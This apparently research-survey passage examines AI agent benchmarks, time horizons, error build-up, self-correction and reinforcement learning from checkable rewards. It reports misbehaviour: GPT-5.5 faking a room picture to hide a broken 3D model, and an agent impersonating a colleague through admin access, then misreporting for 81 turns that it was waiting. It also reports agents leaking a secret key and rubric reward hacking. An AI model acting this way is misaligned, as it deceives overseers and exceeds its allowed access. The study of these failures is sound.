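Agents did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks, which were the shortest. A GDPval task might be to write a price quotation for a medical equipment customer, with the price list attached. An APEX-Agents task might be to work out the value of turning a company into a property trust, with the relevant files mixed in with files from unrelated projects. APEX-Agents' designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the low score partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks.

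The pass marks differ too. A GDPval agent succeeds if the expert prefers its work or calls a tie. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so 74% is less impressive than it would be on a test with right and wrong answers. Brand and Burnham also point out that it is unclear whether the judges think like paying customers or go by superficial quality. Later scores are higher, and the aggregator *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%.

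Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is harder to pass. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, with a median time of 11.5 hours. Judges assess whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Almost half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early.

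The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8% in 2026, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Scores on few benchmarks have risen that fast. In one project that Fable 5 failed, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional to deliver.

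Scoring such work automatically is still difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that inspected the project files, and tuned it until it matched human judges on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, but opening the 3D file showed that its model was a bare, misshapen block.

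### Customers, businesses and robots

Researchers mostly test customer service agents on TAU-bench and its successor. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes a booking or an account, within the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state. In June 2026, Fable 5 led on the telephone support version, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article. The tasks have no recorded human completion times, so they can't be used to calculate a time horizon.

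AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, covers business tasks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. Fable 5, released in June, had scored 17.4%.

Vending-Bench is a longer task in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Its score is the money it ends up with. Converting that dollar balance into a time horizon requires deciding what counts as success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that the model did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at the maximum setting.

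Robots had the shortest horizons. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Progress since then has been rapid, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. However, mistakes in simulation don't cause real spills, and Anthropic ran this test itself.

### The same models on coding and other work

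Anthropic's November figures cover the same models on several kinds of work. The figures are for each model's best effort setting, except for a few that the company marks.

| Benchmark | Work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 32.4% | 49.1% | 42.8% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 56.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks | 31.4% | 51.4% | 41.4% |
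| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 20.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (partial) | Computer use | 83.5% | 89.3% | 79.5% |
| RoboDojo Sim | Robot control | 27.6% | 64.9% | 29.8% |

Coding scores are not consistently higher than scores on other work. We can infer little about horizons from this, because designers make benchmarks hard enough to leave room for improvement, and a 50% score can mean very different things on two benchmarks. Changes in scores are more informative. From one model to the next, the two coding scores rose by 14 and 17 points, AutomationBench by 20, the Remote Labor Index by 23 and robot control by 37. Agents improved at least as fast outside software as within it in the autumn of 2026, despite whatever holds them back there.

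*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) made a more controlled comparison with older models. It covered 21,730 runs of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine benchmarks, all with the same testing software. In its charts, the best agents scored roughly 70% on competitive programming and 40% on two sets of web tasks. None reached 10% on SciCode, where agents write code for scientific algorithms. Scores differed more between the two kinds of coding than between competitive programming and the web tasks.

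Harnesses built for one kind of task usually did better than a general-purpose harness running the same model. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of real software bugs, and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. Some of the weaker performance that people attribute to general work may therefore come from using a general-purpose harness, which would also have made the agent worse at coding.

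Coding agents and general agents have also become harder to distinguish. The Center for AI Safety now runs its freelance projects in Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for seeing and clicking on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, and often avoided the visible application. This worked well for structured data, but in one task the model edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

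### Why agents fail at this work

Misplaced clicks explain less of agents' failure on computer tasks now than they seemed to in 2025. METR cites the original OSWorld study, where more than 75% of 550 failed attempts included a click in the wrong place, often after a sensible plan. But misplaced clicks could not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page as text. GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot in complicated professional software, and *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that basic control of the screen is no longer the main problem.

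Perception still limits agents when things move or the result is visual. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button and works out where to click, but by then the button has moved. A person would hardly notice the difficulty. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents and 44% were hard. These percentages match one and four out of nine, so there may have been as few as nine such tasks.

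Missing tools are another plausible cause, particularly for freelance work. Brand and Burnham report that the first Remote Labor Index tests had a one-hour limit and little of the right software installed. Photoshop does not run on the agents' Linux computers, so they had to use weaker substitutes. But when the testers extended the time and added software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The later rise to 15.8% came with both a stronger model and a better harness, in which a second agent criticises the work and sends it back. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

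Broken environments are common in coding too. Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle such as a crashed browser, a missing file or an unavailable code library in roughly 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, two of which consisted largely of writing or running code.

A better explanation for the OSWorld 2.0 results is that the agents lose track of information. They forget a rule from the instructions, or fail to act on a message they have read. In a purchasing task, a colleague's chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the approved suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed an approval. Most of what matters in a software project is in files that the agent can search again, whereas in this kind of work some of it is in someone's inbox and may change before the agent finishes.

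Working with other people adds a difficulty that these benchmarks hardly test. Only six of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to ask the user something. In a visa task with missing financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete application without asking. The three office benchmarks include no conversation, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with the client. Ho gives the example of email, where a model can write a decent reply in seconds but may not know what two people agreed over lunch or whether the recipient wants the job. Agents could do well on every benchmark in the table above and still need frequent help in an office.

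Some mistakes also cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scored them zero, the same as an agent that declined to answer. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent published a secret key along with some code, and another used up a computer's remaining disk space to finish an audio task. A coding agent that breaks a file can usually restore the old version, but software work has irreversible steps too, such as publishing a secret key.

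The risk of such mistakes affects how long people let agents run unattended more directly than it affects benchmark scores. Someone who would accept a 50% success rate on a code change, with tests to catch the failures, may want 99% before letting an agent make payments. OpenAI reports that the rate of bad outcomes on its internal test of risky computer use fell from 22.0% for its previous model to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

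### Where task length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. METR left a benchmark out of its main results if doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than about 1.28 for most models.

When AI models answer questions about videos, their success rate falls only slowly as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger effect, METR ran a small model on 3,000 questions for which someone had marked the relevant parts of the video. The length of those parts made little or no difference to the model's success rate. A question usually depends on a few moments in the video, so a longer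 video does not add many steps.

On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, so price did not work as a substitute for the time a job takes a human. METR found this surprising because the work looked similar to benchmarks where human time predicts success well. Kwa still had no explanation in January 2026.

The Remote Labor Index is the most important case because it covers the widest range of paid work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. An agent can finish digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. No task length yet separates the projects that agents can do from those they cannot. However, the success rates were all below 16%, so a decline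 with length might still appear as models improve.

On OSWorld 2.0, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but some short tasks are also hard because of what they require. XLANG Lab concludes that trends from software only partly carry over to general computer use.

### Whether thirty minutes fits

Thirty minutes is a reasonable guess for agents' time horizon on operating a computer through its screen during a few months of 2026. The horizon was one to two and a half minutes in early 2025 and between 9 and 33 minutes for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's strict score suggests about an hour. All the 2026 figures are extrapolations from overall scores, and nobody appears to have measured such a horizon directly.

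The same arithmetic gives very different horizons for office work. Opus 4.6 scored 30% on two-hour APEX-Agents tasks, which implies a horizon of about 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on seven-hour GDPval tasks, which implies about 23 hours, longer than the roughly six-hour software horizon that Lee gives for GPT-5.2. GDPval's easier pass mark inflates the second figure, but correcting for it is unlikely to bring the horizon down to half an hour. Freelance projects have no meaningful figure, and the horizon for making coffee was two minutes.

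The thirty minutes could also refer to run time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75 for the previous model. Astra also scored higher, so its shorter run time was a sign of greater ability. On the Remote Labor Index, agents may work for up to 24 hours on a project.

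## How errors build up over a run, and what checking changes

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If the agent can catch most of its mistakes in time, it can complete much longer tasks without getting better at the individual steps. In principle, a difference in how many mistakes an agent catches could be enough to let it work for eight hours on one kind of task but only thirty minutes on another.

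### A fixed risk at every step

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, the agent gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time and 300 steps only 5% of the time. Half of all runs have failed by step 69. The number of steps at which success falls to some level s is

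n = ln s / ln(1 − e)

For 50% success and a small e, this is close to 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step scores almost the same on a short test, but the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 138.

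Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements without counting steps. He assumed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute a human would need for the task. Success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, as in radioactive decay:

p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would succeed on half of eight-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks. So if it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

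On this model, an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, these are about 2 hours 35 minutes, 73 minutes and 7 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, which Ord thought close enough to the prediction given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

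### Adding checks

Now suppose the agent checks its work, and catches and repairs a share d of its mistakes before they do any harm. Only the mistakes it misses are fatal, so the error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − d). The number of steps at 50% success becomes about

0.69 / (e(1 − d))

An agent that catches a fraction d of its mistakes can take 1/(1 − d) times as many steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. Going from thirty minutes to eight hours requires a horizon 16 times as long, so 1 − d must be 1/16, which means the agent has to catch 15 out of every 16 mistakes, or about 94%. With a 1% error rate per step, this moves the 50% point from 69 steps to about 1,100.

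| Share of mistakes caught and repaired | Horizon multiplied by | Horizon, starting from 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour |
| 75% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 87.5% | 8 | 4 hours |
| 93.75% | 16 | 8 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 50 hours |

Most of the gain in horizon comes from catching the last few mistakes. An agent that starts catching half of its mistakes gains thirty minutes, while one that goes from catching 14 in 16 to 15 in 16 gains four hours. Small differences in the quality of checks could therefore produce large differences in horizon between fields. But general work allows some checking too, so coding needs better checks to keep the same lead. If an agent catches half of its mistakes in general work, it has to catch 31 out of 32 in coding to have a horizon 16 times as long.

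The calculation assumes that the checks are right. A check that passes faulty work lowers d, and one that rejects good work can be worse, because the agent may break something that was fine. Suppose the agent still catches 15 of every 16 mistakes, but false alarms lead it to spoil one good step in a thousand. With an error rate of 1%, its horizon becomes about 6 times as long, instead of 16. Agents also tend to believe bad feedback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studies agents that receive corrupted tool results and describes the problem as over-trust.

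The agent also has to be able to undo its mistakes. If one mistake in ten is permanent, such as a payment to the wrong person, even perfect checking after the fact can lengthen the horizon at most tenfold. Catching 15 out of 16 of the other mistakes makes the horizon 6.4 times as long. Restoring the agent from a saved copy of its state does not solve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments.

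Finally, repairs have to take few steps, since each added step can itself go wrong. An agent that sees a test fail just after a small edit has only that edit to fix, whereas a company that finds out after a year that its market-entry plan was wrong has lost that year. Tests and version control bring much software work fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but work such as emailing customers or moving money often falls far short of them.

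### Why the measured curves are flatter

In practice, success falls more gradually with task length than a constant rate predicts. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how the risk of death or breakdown changes over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. When k is below 1, agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts and better on long ones. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

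The table compares predictions for an agent with an eight-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's own formula with its usual slope of 0.6.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% | 20% |

The two flatter curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton compared them on 14 models, and each fit better on seven. But they differ greatly at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, and he concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

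Hamilton and Ord both took a k below 1 to mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, so an agent that survives the early part of a task will probably finish it. But the same flat curve can appear when the risk stays constant during each run, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of the tasks and 40 hours on the other half, with constant risk within each half. It would succeed on 73% of two-hour tasks overall. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, that 73% would imply success on 29% of eight-hour tasks, but the agent would actually succeed on 47%. It would fail nearly all the harder eight-hour tasks and complete most of the easier ones. Its risk seems to fall with task length only because nearly all its successes on long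 tasks are on the easier ones.

METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ in this way. Its GPT-5 agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and always succeeded or always failed on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern for other models. All the runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if each outcome had depended only on the model, the task's length and chance.

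*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a success curve with a slope of 0.6 is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, so it uses repeated runs to distinguish these cases. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on tasks of a given length as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. Two successes in a row should be rarer than that if the risk falls during a task, and more common if it rises.

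When the paper applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five leading models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the risk seemed to rise. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer. If long tasks contain harder steps from the beginning, the risk can seem to rise even when the agent doesn't get worse as it works.

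"Running out of stamina" is therefore a poor explanation for many failures on METR's tasks. An agent that fails a task on every attempt probably can't do some part of it, and would fail that part even if it started there. Checks help less with such failures, because an agent that finds out a part is wrong still can't do it. Random slips better explain the failures on tasks with mixed results. The distinction isn't perfect, since an agent with a 5% chance of success will fail all six of six attempts about 74% of the time, and that low chance could come from many small risks of a slip.

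Length seems to matter among similar tasks. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 interactive tasks from six families and compared short and long tasks within each family. The success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest (confidence interval 29 to 58). The longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways, and the paper does not claim that length caused the failures.

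### Long runs of easy steps

To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues made every step easy. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 1% error rate would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went on.

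Part of the reason was that the models were reading their own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that anywhere from none to a large share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfectly accurate. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it happens because models learn in training to continue whatever pattern they see.

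Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the risk of a mistake was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini one in 540.

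Leading agents now usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably explains little of their trouble with long tasks. Something similar may still happen when an agent builds on a bad plan or a mistaken note. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from more realistic tests and judged how many resembled self-conditioning: about 20% on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% in a simulated online shop, and 48% on household tasks in a text-based world. They warn that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is often subjective.

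*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) looked at which parts of a simple task fail first. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. This was partly because the task got harder, since the later records included repeats from much further back.

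The model's count was easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. When he instead added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. But when a message before each record gave the true count, the model corrected the error within two steps in all 20 runs.

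With enough checking, even very long runs can succeed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. In earlier tests, models working through the whole puzzle alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues instead handled each move separately, giving the model only the information it needed for that move. They repeated each request until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes, and threw out badly formed answers. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

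If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the system chooses the wrong move about once in a million, which leaves about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly. Requiring a lead of four cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99 and raises the chance of finishing correctly to about 99%.

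The votes worked in place of an outside check only because the researchers had already divided the puzzle into small steps with exact answers, and the right answer to each step was also the one the model was most likely to give. If most of the votes share the same misunderstanding, the system will choose the wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly with their running totals. Voting suits much open-ended work even less, because nobody has divided the work into steps and two good answers may not match.

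### Correcting mistakes with and without outside help

Models are much less successful at finding their own mistakes unaided. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected 346 wrong answers to school maths problems from three older models and asked each model to check its work. The models corrected between 17% and 29% of their errors. They varied even more in how often they noticed errors, with GPT-3.5 recognising 82% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%.

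The most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30 and corrected five, so the difference may be chance. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misunderstanding the question, which are harder to spot on a second reading. If so, that would be a problem for long unsupervised runs. Li also tested only answers that were already wrong, so the results don't show how often checking turns a right answer wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites earlier evidence that self-correction without outside feedback can make reasoning worse.

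Agents using tools do not seem much better. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of multi-turn tasks and used a stronger model to identify its mistakes. Qwen3-8B made at least one mistake in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. It later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, and fixed all its mistakes in only 14% of the runs that contained any. In the simple repair model, catching 19% of mistakes would lengthen a thirty-minute horizon to about 37 minutes.

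Longer runs also make mistakes harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps in records of agents' work. They were 11 to 22 percentage points worse at finding the first mistake on the longest quarter of the records than on the full set. The repair model treats d as constant, but an agent reviewing its own work may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the run gets longer, even though longer runs require it to catch more.

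Outside feedback helps much more, although a single correction is often not enough. In *CCTU* (2026), a program gave models detailed feedback on which rule they had broken while using tools. Claude Opus 4.6 then corrected 65% of its violations, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. By the same arithmetic, a 65% repair rate turns thirty minutes into about 87. If the model could try again after each failure, with a 65% chance of success each time, three attempts would fix about 96% of violations, which is more than 15 in 16. But real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a rule will often misunderstand it again.

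The closest thing to a direct test is StaminaBench, where agents improved up to twelvefold when they could see the test results and try again. In the repair model, a twelvefold gain means catching 11 out of 12 mistakes. This gain is the agents' best result on small, fully specified coding jobs, so it doesn't prove that checking causes the gap between coding and general work. But it shows that good feedback can produce most of a sixteenfold difference with the same model and the same task.

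Feedback is useful only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

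In another reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the office chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat software accepted each step, so no error message appeared.

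Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agents would have followed again after the reset. Wang and colleagues judged that other checks would have caught most of the failures. These include having a separate model look for evidence the agents had ignored, setting the conditions for success at the start, and comparing an agent's beliefs with what is actually there. In the chat example, the last of these could have meant checking who had received the message.

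## How training on checkable tasks favours coding

Automatic checks also affect how good a model becomes during training. AI companies now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Software has far more tasks that suit this method than most fields, which may explain much of why agents are better at coding than at other work.

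### One bug, eight attempts

A typical training task starts as a bug that someone has already fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team turns these fixes into tasks. The team takes a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and separates the repair from the new tests that came with it. It then restores the unrepaired code inside a container, which is a packaged copy of a working system that a lab can restart from the same state any number of times. Finally, it checks that the new tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

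The model gets the broken code and a description of the problem, but not the repair. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the model make eight separate attempts at each task. In each one it works as an agent, reading files, editing code and running commands until it stops. In the simplest scheme, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training software then compares each reward with the others:

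advantage = own reward − average reward of the other seven attempts

If two of the eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The software then makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the choices in the successful runs and slightly less likely to repeat those in the failed runs. Zhang and colleagues used 256 runs for each update, then repeated the process with the updated model.

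The model can learn without anyone showing it how to fix the bug or reading what it wrote. The method can also teach a model to keep working longer. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, even though the developers penalised runs that exceeded a maximum length.

### Why long tasks cost more to train on

A single update based on 256 runs would take 2,048 hours of agent time if each run lasted eight hours, but about 21 hours if each lasted five minutes. The longer runs would provide no more feedback, because each run ends in one pass or fail.

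That result doesn't show which steps led to it. Every step in a successful run gets the same credit, including an hour spent on the wrong file, and a failed run penalises even the good work done before a single late mistake. These errors average out over many runs, but long tasks have more steps to assess and a lab can run them fewer times. In principle, a lab could restart the agent many times from each step and count how often it succeeded. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this impractical for long coding runs, and adds that running the tests is already a bottleneck. *The Verification Horizon* lists assigning credit to individual steps as an open problem.

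A passing run also earns the same reward however the agent got there. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare its own runs with the same result and judge which showed better debugging. The preferred runs got a small bonus, never enough to rank a failure above a pass. The bonus improved results for two Qwen3 models on sets of real bugs, but the method depends on the model's ability to recognise good work.

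The model learns nothing from very hard tasks when all eight attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight about 92% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues collected tasks that involve building a whole feature, their screening model failed every attempt on 83% of them. They therefore spent most of the training attempts on tasks that the model had already solved at least once. A lab can't start with week-long projects, because the model has to succeed occasionally before training can make it succeed often. Software has tasks of every size, from one-line repairs upwards, so some are usually at the right level of difficulty.

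### Why code suits the method

Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers made about 800,000 checkable tasks in at least nine programming languages. They used real bugs and also planted new bugs in working programs. They kept a planted bug only if it made an existing test fail and removing it made the test pass. This took little work because programmers had already written and published the code and its tests for their own purposes.

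Some tasks have faulty tests or instructions. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions that refer to private chat messages, and tests that pass only if the code repeats the original programmer's spelling mistake. Such faults were most common among the tasks that models never solved, so some tasks that seemed hard were actually broken. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes mostly automatic audits, in which agents look for tests that check for something the instructions don't mention, or that an agent could pass without doing the work.

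To train an agent on market-entry plans the way it does on coding tasks, a lab would need several plans for the same company and a quick verdict on each. But the company can follow only one plan, and its sales a year later will also depend on its competitors and the economy. Negotiations are hard to repeat from the same starting point because the other side remembers the first attempt. A language model can play the other side and start afresh each time, but then the agent learns to negotiate with that model rather than with people. Someone also has to decide whether a lower price was worth angering the supplier.

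### Whether progress has followed the checks

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI studied four measures of AI progress. Progress had sped up on three of them: METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index that combines many benchmarks. On these three, a trend two to three times steeper for reasoning models fitted the data best. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when labs were also using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

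The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it also tests whether models can write working code. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, checkable tasks speed up progress only when labs also train on similar tasks. But WeirdML had little early data, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. None of the four measures covers open-ended work specifically, so the study can't show that progress on such work fell behind.

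A training experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were given maths problems, and a program checked their final answers. For the others, a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences) scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

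| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, answer checked | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Compared with the other method, training with answer checks improved maths and code much more than conversation. An earlier model, trained with answer checks on 46 times as many questions from many fields, still scored only 30.3% on the conversation test. This supports the idea that training with automatic checks improves checkable tasks more than other tasks.

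But the last row weakens a simple version of that idea, because the model trained on chat prompts did almost as well in maths and code without any answer checks. A learned judge of quality can evidently replace a check for short answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, because it used single responses and another language model judged the conversations.

### Grading work that has no tests

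The most common replacement for tests is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade the work. The model might check whether a memo names the main competitors, estimates costs and addresses the client's question. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that combining rubrics for open questions with exact checks for closed ones works better than either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two responses at a time under criteria adapted to the task, because absolute scores can be too crude.

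Models can also learn to satisfy the rubric while producing worse work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that rubric-trained responses became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. Stronger graders reduced the problem but could not remove it when the rubric left out something important. For example, it is easy to reward a memo for mentioning a risk, but much harder to specify in advance that it should not include too many minor ones.

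The Qwen Team had similar trouble grading web pages. Its graders used an average of 26 criteria per page. They ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When graders saw only the code and screenshots, the model in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the grader clicked through the page in a browser.

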